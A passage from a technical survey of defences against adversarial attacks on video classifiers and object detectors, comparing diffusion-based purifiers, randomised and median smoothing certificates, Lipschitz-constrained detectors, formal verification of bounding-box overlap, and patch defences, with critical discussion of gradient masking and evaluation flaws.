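4. Adjust each estimate. One loss pushes it away from the encoded input, which contains the attack. Another penalises differences between neighbouring frames, after allowing for movement with optical flow, an estimate of where each part of the picture moves.
5. Decode the six estimates and the final result, classify all seven, and return the most common label.

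Jiang and colleagues tested the parts separately, again with NL on UCF101 at 4/255:

| Parts in use | Clean | Gray-box PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 98.0 | 36.6 | 13.9 |
| First frame's noise on every frame | 97.0 | 94.1 | 39.6 |
| The same, with voting | 97.0 | 95.1 | 69.3 |
| The same, with adjustment but no voting | 89.1 | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| All parts | 96.0 | 94.1 | 100 |

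Copying the first frame's noise provides almost all of the protection against the gray-box attack, while voting and adjustment help mainly against the adaptive attack. The loss that keeps neighbouring frames consistent contributed little. Removing it changed none of the scores under PGD. Under TT, removing it changed the gray-box score by 4.0 points (about four clips) and the adaptive score by 2.0 points (about two clips).

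On an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, VideoPure took 8.5 seconds per clip, while DiffPure took 37.8 seconds with DDPM and 3.0 seconds with DDIM.

### Why a perfect score is a warning sign

An attacker who knows about VideoPure can still run the gray-box attack, which left accuracy at 94.1%. VideoPure's true accuracy against an adaptive attacker therefore cannot be higher than 94.1%, yet the measured score was 100%. That score was also higher than the one on clean clips, so the adaptive attack was less effective than leaving the clips unchanged.

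The result did not change when Jiang and colleagues raised the budget:

| Budget | DiffPure (DDPM), gray-box | DiffPure (DDPM), adaptive | VideoPure, gray-box | VideoPure, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.2 | 72.3 | 94.1 | 100 |
| 8/255 | 82.2 | 40.6 | 85.1 | 100 |
| 16/255 | 67.3 | 32.7 | 73.3 | 100 |

As expected, DiffPure loses accuracy as the perturbation budget grows and when the attacker knows about the defence. VideoPure's score under adaptive attack stays constant, which is a classic sign of gradient masking. Lin and colleagues checked their purifiers for masking by raising the budget to 128/255, and accuracy fell to 30% and 35%.

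The likely cause is the BPDA approximation, which fits diffusion poorly. VideoPure's adjustment stage may make the error worse. If z is the denoised clip and z₀ the encoded input, pushing z away from z₀ gives roughly

z′ = z + c(z − z₀)

for some positive c. The attacker's perturbation is in z₀, which enters with a minus sign. If denoising has removed most of the perturbation from z, what remains in z′ points the opposite way. An attacker who assumes that the output equals the input would then push the clip towards the correct label. This would explain why adjustment without voting scored 99.0% under attack but only 89.1% on clean clips, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

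Jiang and colleagues attribute the score to VideoPure's adjustments and vote, which they say trap the attack in a local optimum, so the loss stops rising. They also say that VideoPure has no randomness for EOT to average out. They show that the loss stays almost flat over 20 attack steps, which explains why PGD fails but is also a symptom of gradient masking.

In the VideoPure paper's own experiments, some perturbations still fooled the defence. VideoPure kept 55.4% accuracy against the standard TT attack and 80.2% against a version designed to account for the defence. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack that computes gradients through the diffusion process. Under this attack, VideoPure kept 89.1% accuracy on the NL video classifier but only 63.4% on SlowFast, where DiffPure with DDPM kept 77.2%.

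On 30 UCF101 clips attacked with AutoAttack, VideoPure kept 73.3% accuracy, DiffPure with DDPM 26.7% and temporal shuffling 3.3%. The sample was small because one component of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours per clip. VideoPure's score of 22 out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 86%, so the test shows a clear lead over DiffPure but gives only a rough estimate of VideoPure's accuracy. AutoAttack also used the same poor approximation of the purifier, so a better attack could lower the score.

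It is fairer to compare each defence's lowest score across the six attacks in the main experiments, for each of two classifiers on two datasets. VideoPure's lowest scores range from 55.4% to 66.0%, while DiffPure with DDPM's range from 39.6% to 54.0%. VideoPure is ahead in all four cases, by 7 to 22 points. In three of them, however, VideoPure's lowest score came from an attack not adapted to the defence, so its accuracy against a competent adaptive attacker is probably lower still.

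### DiffHammer, a stronger attack on random purifiers

Averaging gradients over random draws assumes that one perturbation can fool most of them. In 2024, Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer*, showed that this often fails for diffusion purifiers. If half of the draws call for making a pixel brighter and the other half for making it darker, the average gradient is close to zero and the attack makes no progress. At each iteration, their attack, also called DiffHammer, does the following:

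1. Purify the image ten times with different random noise.
2. Estimate which of the ten results a single perturbation could fool together.
3. Give those results more weight and combine their gradients.
4. Send the combined gradient back through one representative purification, which takes about a tenth of the time of going through all ten.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.7% accuracy under BPDA, 52.7% under PGD with more accurate gradients, and 42.5% under DiffHammer. Because purification is random, an attacker can also submit the same image repeatedly until the defence fails. When one success in ten tries counted as a win for the attacker, DiffPure kept only 22.7%. *DiffBreak* similarly found that diffusion purification collapses once the test uses correct gradients and allows repeated tries.

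### FMVP and its results

Tang and colleagues released FMVP in January 2026. It builds on *FlowPure* (2025), an image purifier that learns a direct path from an attacked image to a clean one. Tang and colleagues argue that learning this path directly suits video poorly, because an attacked clip and its clean version are so similar that the network can get a low loss by changing almost nothing. FMVP therefore damages the clip before cleaning it.

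In training, it replaces a random share of the pixel values with Gaussian noise. This breaks up the perturbation but leaves enough neighbouring pixels to rebuild the scene. If x₀ is the damaged clip and x₁ the clean one, the points between them lie on a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, for t from 0 to 1

The velocity along this line is always x₁ − x₀. A 3D network v learns to predict it by minimising ‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖². A second loss compares spatial frequencies. It weights errors in coarse shapes up to eleven times as heavily as errors in fine detail, where Tang and colleagues expect most of the attack to be.

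To purify a new clip, FMVP damages it in the same way, then adds a tenth of the predicted velocity in each of ten steps. It needs so few steps because the path is straight.

Tang and colleagues trained one version on PGD attacks, one on CW (an attack that searches for very small perturbations) and one on clean clips with added noise. The table gives results for C3D, an early 3D convolutional classifier, with a budget of 8/255. Each cell shows UCF101 first and HMDB-51 second.

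| Defence | Gray-box PGD | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure with DDPM | 70 / 75 | 8 / 9 |
| Temporal shuffling | 74 / 71 | 6 / 5 |
| Defence patterns | 56 / 51 | 19 / 21 |
| FlowPure | 77 / 81 | 12 / 16 |
| FMVP, trained on PGD | 84 / 91 | 20 / 24 |
| FMVP, trained on noise | 78 / 89 | 31 / 33 |

The defences rank differently depending on how much the attacker knows. Defence patterns are the weakest method against gray-box PGD but beat every other earlier defence under DiffHammer. Training FMVP on PGD helps against PGD, but the version trained on plain noise does better against DiffHammer. The paper's headline scores of over 87% against PGD and 89% against CW come from two versions of FMVP, each tested against the attack it was trained on.

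Even FMVP's best version fails on about two thirds of the clips under DiffHammer, and the true failure rate may be higher. To save memory, Tang and colleagues computed the attack's gradients through a four-step version of the purifier but tested the perturbations on the ten-step version. They also used five random draws per iteration instead of the original attack's ten. On images, halving the number of draws raised DiffPure's score by 1.4 points and another purifier's by 7.5. FMVP uses a new random mask each time, so repeated attempts are also a risk, but Tang and colleagues report no score for them.

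FMVP's advantage in speed is clearer. On an RTX 4090, it took 1.44 seconds per clip, compared with 35.91 seconds for DiffPure with DDPM and 3.62 seconds with DDIM. Each clip had only 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels. At 30 frames per second, 16 consecutive frames last about half a second, so FMVP running on one such card could not clean every frame from a live camera in real time.

### Why the two papers' scores are not comparable

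It is tempting to set VideoPure's 73.3% under AutoAttack beside FMVP's 31–33% under DiffHammer and conclude that VideoPure is better. But almost everything about the tests differs:

| | VideoPure | FMVP |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | NL, SlowFast | C3D, I3D |
| Clip size | 32 frames, 224 × 224 | 16 frames, 112 × 112 |
| Main budget | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| Test clips per dataset | 100 or 101 (30 for AutoAttack) | 500 |
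| Strongest attacks | DiffAttack, AutoAttack | DiffHammer |
| Robust accuracy | share of attacked clips classified correctly | share of misclassified clips that the purifier corrects |

The two definitions of robust accuracy can give different numbers for the same outcome. Suppose an attack fools the undefended classifier on 90 of 100 clips. The purifier corrects 45 of those 90 and leaves the other 10 clips correct. FMVP's definition gives 50%, and VideoPure's gives 55%.

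Both papers report results for DiffPure with DDPM, but these results do not put the two papers' scores on a common scale. Jiang and colleagues measured 72.3% under adaptive PGD at 4/255 and 40.6% at 8/255, while Tang and colleagues measured 8–9% under DiffHammer at 8/255. The larger budget explains part of the gap between 72.3% and 8–9%, and the rest could come from differences in the attack, the classifier, the clips or how the score was defined. Tang and colleagues did not test VideoPure, so neither paper compares it with FMVP.

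### Cleaned images, boxes and keypoints

*Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) states that, for classifiers, a purified image only needs to have the same label as the original. A purifier may therefore move an edge or redraw a hand, as long as the image still shows a person playing tennis.

Detectors and pose estimators have less room for error. At a strict IoU threshold of 0.75, a predicted box 100 pixels square counts as wrong if it is shifted sideways by 15 pixels. For a 20-pixel box, a shift of three pixels is enough. VideoPure's encoder represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels with four numbers, so it could plausibly blur or shift edges by three pixels. The tolerance for locating a wrist on a small figure is similarly narrow, though the experiments below cover only detectors.

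Some video methods need changes before they can work with object detectors. VideoPure returns the majority label from seven predictions instead of a clean clip, and seven sets of boxes have no obvious majority. Temporal shuffling does not protect a detector that processes one frame at a time, and it would give a tracker the frames in the wrong order. DiffPure and FMVP return images or clips, so a detector can use their output directly.

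In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of how cleaning images affects a detector's bounding boxes. They added Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern, to 999 COCO images of vehicles. They then passed each image through a simple autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, before giving it to a YOLOv5 detector.

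| | mAP, all thresholds | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 28.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| With noise | 16.4 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| With noise, then cleaned | 17.0 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

Cleaning raised the score by 3.0 points at the lenient threshold and lowered it by 0.8 at the strict one. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to fine detail that the autoencoder lost. This fits the concern about edges, but the drop is small and the autoencoder is very basic, with a single layer that halves the resolution. The researchers also did not optimise the noise against the detector, so the experiment provides little evidence about real attacks.

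Reconstructing an image does not always reduce a detector's accuracy. *ODPure* (2026) reconstructs images to counter backdoors, a different threat in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger during training. In one of its tests, a YOLO detector's mAP rose from 77.6 to 83.2 on VOC after reconstruction and stayed at 54.3 on COCO.

The most promising results for diffusion come from Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection through Conditional Diffusion Models*. Their method covers parts of the image with a random mosaic and has a diffusion model fill them in, using the original image as a guide. It does this twice. On COCO, PGD lowered the detector's mAP from 67.8 to 40.4, and purification raised it to 62.1. Under MIM, a variant of PGD with momentum, the score went from 44.8 to 62.4. Ye and colleagues list two patch attacks separately, so these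 perturbations probably covered the whole image. (Diffusion can also remove patches, but that is a different problem.)

The recovery is large, but the attack was weak. It left the undefended detector with 60% of its clean score, whereas the PGD attacks of Li and colleagues reduced ordinary detectors' scores almost to zero. Another set of results apparently compares non-adaptive with adaptive PGD attacks on COCO, with purified images scoring 61.1 and 61.4 respectively. As with VideoPure, an attack that gains nothing from knowing the defence may be badly designed.

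## Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz limits for boxes and clips

A certificate covers every attack within its perturbation budget, including those nobody has tried, whereas a purifier that withstands one attack may fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input, was the first method to provide certificates for classifiers on full-size ImageNet images.

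### How a vote leads to a guarantee

Suppose there are only two labels, and the classifier returns label A on a share p of the noisy copies of an image. An attacker then changes the image by δ, which moves the centre of the noise. Cohen and colleagues asked which classifier, out of all those with the same share p, would lose the most votes. It turns out to be one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the share falls from p to

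Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the normal distribution function. Label A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the two-label case of the radius R. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.3 can lower the share to 0.75 at worst. Every other classifier with the same p loses fewer votes, so the guarantee holds without any knowledge of the network's design. This is why the method looks suited to a detector, whose many stages are hard to analyse.

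To certify a prediction on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate its share of the votes. This took 110 seconds per image with a ResNet-50. Predicting without a certificate used only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but the method gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

The table shows their ImageNet results in percent. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with a proof that the label stays the same for any perturbation within the stated radius.

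| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

These radii are small compared with the budgets used in most attacks. If an attacker changes every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8 levels, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 12. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of only up to a third of a level when every value changes equally. Cullen et al. (2025) warn in *Position* of security risks when users expect more from a "guaranteed" defence than it provides.

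Clean accuracy also falls, because ordinary networks handle heavy noise badly (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images. The alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an ordinary network.

### Why coordinates need a median

Voting only works if different noisy copies can give exactly the same answer. If a box's left edge is at pixel 320.1, 319.8 and 320.4 in three noisy copies, each value gets one vote.

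The obvious replacement is the average, and a version of the same theorem limits how far an attack can move it. For a given ε and σ, this limit depends only on the average and on the lowest and highest values the coordinate could take, so it is the same whether the noisy copies agree to within a pixel or are scattered across the whole picture. If the left edge averages 320 in an image 640 pixels wide, and the attack's length ε is half of σ, the theorem guarantees only that the attacked average lies between 640 · Φ(−0.5) = 197 and 640 · Φ(0.5) = 443. Averages are also sensitive to outliers. If the predicted edge is at 100 in 99 copies and at 600 in one, the average is 105 and the median is still 100.

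Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, therefore used the median, which has a limit that tightens when the copies agree. The derivation turns the coordinate back into a question with two answers:

1. Choose a threshold t and check, for each noisy copy, whether the coordinate is at most t. The answer is yes or no, so the result for two labels applies.
2. Let q be the share of yes answers for the original image. A change of length ε can lower it to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ) at worst.
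3. Set t at the percentile Φ(ε/σ) of the original coordinates, so that q = Φ(ε/σ). After the attack, the share is still at least Φ(0), or one half.
4. At least half of the attacked copies now have a coordinate of t or less, so their median is at most t.

The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit. If h_p(x) is the value at percentile p of the noisy coordinates for image x, then for every δ with an ℓ2 length below ε,

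h_Φ(−ε/σ)(x) ≤ median(x + δ) ≤ h_Φ(ε/σ)(x)

With ε/σ = 0.5, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the 31st percentile of the left edge is 318 and the 69th is 323, no attack within the budget can move the median outside that five-pixel range, whereas the limit on the average allowed a range of 246 pixels.

More noise brings the two percentiles closer to the median, but it also makes the detector less consistent, so the values at those percentiles may move further apart. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44 and the limits are at about the 7th and 93rd percentiles. The limits are therefore narrow only if the detector gives similar outputs for nearly all the noisy copies.

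The method works for any model that outputs a number. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) applied it to models that score image quality, again with 2,000 noisy copies per image. A small denoiser did almost as well as larger ones 10 to 100 times slower, which matters because the denoiser has to run on every copy.

### From a changing set of boxes to a fixed list

Median smoothing requires the same coordinate in every copy, but a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change with the noise. If one extra box appears at the top of the list, every later box moves down a place, and the method ends up comparing the edges of different objects. Chiang and colleagues reduced this problem as follows:

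1. Add noise to the image 2,000 times and pass each copy through a denoiser.
2. Run the complete detector on each copy, including NMS.
3. Sort the boxes into bins by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid. A dog that the detector finds in only some copies then cannot displace the cars.
4. Within each bin, order the boxes by location and fill the remaining places with infinite values.
5. Take the median of each coordinate in each place, and use the percentiles to limit how far it can move. The label counts as a fifth coordinate, and the certificate requires its upper and lower limits to be equal.

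If a place is empty in most of the noisy copies, its median is infinite and it produces no box. To prove that a box cannot vanish, the upper limit must be finite too. With 2,000 samples and the 99.999% confidence that Chiang and colleagues required, that limit is roughly the 1,900th smallest value, so the box has to appear in the same place in about 95% of the noisy copies.

They tested the method on a COCO test set of 5,000 images, without retraining the detectors. Certified mAP is a lower limit on the score under any attack of length 0.36. All scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

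| Detector | Clean mAP | Certified mAP |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, no smoothing | 48.7 | – |
| YOLOv3, no bins | 21.5 | 1.2 |
| YOLOv3, bins by label | 29.8 | 3.3 |
| YOLOv3, bins by label and position | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the denoiser | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Mask R-CNN, all steps | 30.5 | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, all steps | 29.9 | 1.5 |

This was the first certified defence for object detectors, and the guarantee was very weak. Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's clean score by a third, and the certified score was less than a tenth of the original. The guarantee also covered only tiny perturbations, up to a length of 0.36. Spread evenly over a 640 × 480 colour image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by a tenth of a level on the 0–255 scale. Evaluating the test set took ten million passes through the detector.

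The smoothed detector is probably more robust than its certificate guarantees. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it directly, recall fell by only 1.1%, whereas the certificate allows for the loss of nearly everything. Their attack used just five noisy copies to estimate each gradient, so a stronger one might narrow this large gap. Part of the gap comes from the calculation of certified precision, which counts every box that might appear under some perturbation, even if no single perturbation could produce them all.

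### What moving edges do to IoU

A limit in pixels is useful only if the box still counts as correct. Chiang and colleagues check this by setting each of the four edges to its lowest or highest permitted value and taking, from the 16 resulting boxes, the one with the smallest IoU with the true box.

Suppose that the predicted box matches the true one exactly and is s pixels square, and that each edge may move m pixels either way. The worst case is for all four edges to move inwards. The box that remains has sides of s − 2m and lies entirely inside the true one, so the lowest IoU is

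(1 − 2m/s)²

| Box | Each edge may move | Lowest IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 5 pixels | 0.81 |
| 100 × 100 | 20 pixels | 0.36 |
| 20 × 20 | 5 pixels | 0.25 |

Moving the edges by five pixels does little harm to the large box but is enough to make the small one fail every common threshold. An IoU of at least 0.5 is guaranteed if the edges move by no more than 14.6 pixels for the large box and 2.9 for the small one. At a threshold of 0.75, the limits are 6.7 and 1.3 pixels. The limits are even smaller if the prediction is already slightly off before the attack.

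The calculation is also pessimistic, because median smoothing limits each edge of the box separately. The proof therefore has to allow for all four edges moving inwards at once, even if no single perturbation can do this.

### Certificates for clips

The vote works on video without changes, but the radius is harder to interpret. For a clip of 32 frames, the squared length of the whole change is the sum of the squared lengths in each frame:

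‖δ‖₂² = ‖δ₁‖₂² + … + ‖δ₃₂‖₂²

If an attacker spreads the change evenly over 32 frames, a certified radius of r covers a change of r/√32, or about 0.18r, in each frame. A radius of 0.5 for the clip then covers only about 0.09 per frame. The same radius also covers an attack that puts the full 0.5 into one frame, which may be closer to what an attacker can do. In *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026) point out that using ordinary norms for video assumes an attacker who can add noise to every frame.

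In principle, a video classifier could make up for the smaller radius per frame by averaging frames. Cohen and colleagues observed that large images tolerate more noise than small ones, because their content survives when neighbouring pixels are averaged. If nothing moves in a video, averaging 32 frames divides the standard deviation of the noise by √32, so the defender could use √32 times as much noise and certify a radius √32 times as large. Movement makes this harder, and real video networks fall far short of this gain.

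Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth-Reduce*, tried randomised smoothing on a 3D ResNeXt-101 with about 86% accuracy on UCF101. Adding noise to the clips often caused "catastrophic decreases in accuracy", even though they had trained the network on gradually increasing noise. Memory limits also restricted them to 1,000 noisy copies, compared with the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used for images. If all 1,000 copies agree, the largest radius the formula can certify is about 2.3σ at their confidence level. With 100,000 copies and the confidence level Cohen and colleagues chose, it is about 3.8σ.

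Their method, Smooth-Reduce, tries to get more agreement out of the same network:

1. Sample several overlapping sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames from the clip.
2. Add separate noise to each one.
3. Split each sub-video into chunks of 8 or 16 frames, classify the chunks and average their scores.
4. Combine the scores of the sub-videos, using either their mean or their maximum, and record the winning label.
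5. Repeat with new noise, count the labels and apply the usual formula for the radius.

Both versions certified more clips and larger radii than standard smoothing, and longer chunks and sub-videos did better than shorter ones. Joshi and colleagues still describe the video radii as "somewhat low" and did not test adaptive attacks.

Smooth-Reduce's proof also has a problem. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies when the defender adds noise once to the input that the attacker can change, but Smooth-Reduce adds independent noise to every sub-video. If a frame appears in four sub-videos, the attacker's change to that frame counts four times, while the four sets of noise partly cancel out. In the extreme case where all four sub-videos are the whole clip, averaging them halves the noise that affects a linear classifier. Its labels become more consistent and the formula gives twice the radius,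 although the classifier is no harder to fool. When up to m sub-videos share a frame, the theorem supports a radius of only R/√m, where R is the radius the formula gives. Smooth-Reduce's advantage over standard smoothing may therefore be partly or wholly an error in the calculation, and the lower figures for standard smoothing are the safer evidence.

An older paper, Wu and Kwiatkowska's *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, measures attacks by changes to the optical flow instead of changes to pixels. Wu and Kwiatkowska assume that the network is Lipschitz continuous, which lets them use a finite search to bound the safe distance, the largest change that cannot alter the network's output. A gradient-based search finds successful attacks, which give an upper limit on this distance, while a second search raises a proven lower limit. The gap narrows the longer both run.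 They tested the method on UCF101.

For an object detector that processes a video one frame at a time, the main obstacle is computation. At 30 frames a second, using 2,000 noisy copies per frame, as many as Chiang and colleagues used, would require 60,000 detector passes for every second of video. Even 100 copies per frame would require 3,000 passes, and 100 copies are too few for a certificate of any useful size.

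Certifying each frame would not necessarily protect a tracker. If the certificate allows an edge to move 5 pixels either way, an attacker could shift a box 5 pixels left in one frame and 5 pixels right in the next. At 30 frames a second, that 10-pixel jump looks like a speed of 300 pixels a second, which is the kind of false movement that tracker hijacking exploits. The tracker could lose the object even though every frame passed its IoU test.

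### Limiting the network itself

Smoothing needs many passes because it treats the network as a black box. The alternative is to build a network whose output cannot change much when the input changes slightly. The two approaches are related because smoothing also limits how quickly the vote can change as the input changes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this connection to derive a new certified radius for classifiers.

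A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so if every layer has a constant of 1, the output never moves further than the input. For a classifier, this gives a certificate after a single pass. If the top score leads the next by a margin M, an attacker has to close that margin, and the difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the length of the perturbation. No perturbation shorter than M/√2 can therefore change the label.

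*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to SSD, the one-stage detector used in much of the work on adversarial training. The main difficulty is to limit the layers without making them useless. A linear layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 never lengthens a signal, but it may shorten some signals a great deal. If each of 20 layers shortens a signal by a tenth, only 12% of its length is left. *LipSSD* therefore uses nearly orthogonal layers, which keep lengths roughly the same. It also replaces the usual ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, with one that sorts values, and it changes most of the pooling layers.

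LipSSD limits the Lipschitz constant of the backbone and the part that scores classes, but not of the part that predicts box coordinates, because how well Lipschitz networks can predict continuous values is an open question. The detector therefore has no certificate. Each candidate's class scores can change only gradually, but a small perturbation could still move its box a long way. NMS would then compare different overlaps and might delete a different box.

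Transformers are missing for a similar reason. Nobody has found a satisfactory Lipschitz limit for self-attention, in which each part of the image uses information from every other part. Lébé and colleagues chose SSD because they found the region proposals of two-stage detectors and some of YOLO's modules harder to limit. They also built a version of FCOS, another convolutional one-stage detector.

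The table shows mAP on VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for models trained without adversarial training. The attacks had full access to the model and could change each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 3, which is about 1.5 intensity levels per pixel value if spread evenly. SLipSSD is a variant with looser Lipschitz limits.

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
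| PGD on classification | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| PGD on localisation | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| TOG, vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG, mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

Tighter limits improve scores under attack but lower the clean score. The training loss multiplies the class scores by a temperature, which adjusts this balance. A lower temperature pushes the network towards wider margins. Although the temperature applies only to the classification loss, lowering it also helped against attacks on localisation. Lébé and colleagues suggest that the temperature changes the backbone's features, which fits the earlier evidence from robust backbones.

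Clean accuracy fell less on two more specialised datasets. On KITTI, which contains driving scenes with three classes, LipSSD scored 76.8 on clean images and 65.3 under the classification attack with a budget of 1, compared with 79.8 and 22.9 for SSD. On LARD, which contains simulated runway images, the clean scores were almost equal, at 94.8 for LipSSD and 95.1 for SSD. Under the classification attack, LipSSD scored 22.4 and SSD 2.6, so both lost most of their accuracy. The constrained FCOS scored 67.1 on LARD under that attack, compared with 16.0 for the ordinary version, but its clean score was lower, at 88.8 compared with 96.5. It scored only 37.4 under the attack on localisation, the task whose final layer has no limit.

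### Combining limits with adversarial training

Lébé and colleagues then trained both SSD and SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's method, which generates attacks on classification and localisation separately. They trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 and tested with a budget of 5, again on VOC.

| Attack | In training? | SSD | SLipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| PGD on classification | yes | 16.8 | 13.2 |
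| PGD on localisation | yes | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | no | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| TOG, fabrication | no | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| TOG, vanishing | no | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| TOG, mislabelling | no | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 15 points on unseen attacks comes from the mislabelling attack alone. The other three gains are between 1.6 and 5.2 points, and SLipSSD did slightly worse than SSD against the two attacks used in training. An attacker would choose the attack that does the most damage to each model. For SSD that is DAG, which leaves a score of 15.1, and for SLipSSD it is PGD on classification, which leaves 13.2. By this measure, the Lipschitz limits did not improve on adversarial training, though they made the detector less dependent on which attacks it had trained on.

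The Lipschitz limits add no computation at inference, because the trained weights fit into ordinary layers, but training takes about twice as long. Developers also can't start from standard pretrained weights, which don't satisfy the constraints. This may explain part of the lost accuracy on VOC. A natural next test would be to pretrain a Lipschitz backbone on ImageNet, especially since robust pretraining helped ordinary detectors so much.

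### Verifying the overlap directly

Formal verification can certify a detector without smoothing it or redesigning its layers. The verifier takes a range of possible values for each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each output. For a detector with one object per image, the result is a range for each edge of the bounding box.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, worked out how to turn those ranges into a limit on IoU. (Noémie Cohen, the first author, is not the Cohen of randomised smoothing.) The simple method calculates a range for the area of the box and another for its overlap with the true box, then combines the two. This allows for impossible cases, because the box can be at its largest when the method calculates the area and at its smallest when it calculates the overlap. Take a 100 × 100 box whose edges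 may each move 10 pixels. Its area lies between 6,400 and 14,400, and the overlap is at least 6,400, so the simple method gives a lowest IoU of

6,400 / (10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400) = 0.36

The true minimum IoU is 0.64, so the box is certain to pass a threshold of 0.5, but the simple method would reject it. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues proved that IoU falls steadily as any edge moves away from its true position, so the exact minimum always occurs with every edge at one end of its range, as in the 16 boxes of Chiang and colleagues.

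The difference matters in practice. They tested a small runway detector on 40 LARD images and measured the share of boxes guaranteed to keep an IoU of at least 0.5. CROWN calculated the ranges for the edges in both columns.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Simple method | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| 0.0008 | 0.0% | 27.8% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the smallest of these budgets is a tenth of an intensity level and the largest is a fifth. The network had only three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It always returned exactly one box, so the proof did not have to cover missing objects, competing candidates or NMS. The detector was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway, as the IoU formula would suggest, since a distant runway has a small box. Researchers have verified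 keypoint networks for aircraft landing in a similar way.

Verification has since moved closer to complete detectors. According to Lébé and colleagues, Nirala and Sarkar trained and certified a modified YOLOv2 in 2025, though only for runways in crops of 128 × 128 pixels. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues include NMS and aim to show that small perturbations cannot make an object disappear. They estimate the range of the network's outputs from a distribution of perturbations, then formally verify NMS within that range. The guarantee is probabilistic, so it is weaker than a proof that covers every perturbation in a budget. An attacker, who does not draw perturbations at random, may find one of the rare cases the estimate missed.

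None of these certificates is much use against a printed patch. Completely changing a 30 × 30 pixel square can produce a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 52, more than a hundred times the budget that Chiang and colleagues certified. Certificates against patches therefore rely on other methods.

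## Defences against adversarial patches on object detectors

A patch attacker may set the pixels in one small region to any values but cannot change the rest of the image. If r is a mask that is 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, the attacked image is

x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z

where z is whatever the attacker prints and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The region can be small. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cite an attack that reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0% with a square of 42 × 42 pixels, about 2% of the image. Certified defences rely on the other 98% staying the same.

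### How classifier defences use the unchanged pixels

Derandomised smoothing, the method of Levine and Feizi, replaces the noisy copies of randomised smoothing with strips of the image. The classifier labels one vertical strip at a time, with everything else blanked out, and the most frequent label wins. If strips are s pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, the patch touches at most m + s − 1 strips. At worst, it moves all of those votes from the winner to the runner-up, so no patch of that size can change the result if the winner leads by more than

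2(m + s − 1)

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and has 32 strips, including those that wrap around the edge. If each strip is 4 pixels wide and the patch is 5 pixels wide, the patch can change up to 8 votes, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. The guarantee is exact because the method counts every strip instead of sampling. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images against 5 × 5 patches, with 83.8% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% of images against 42 × 42 patches, with 44.6% clean accuracy.

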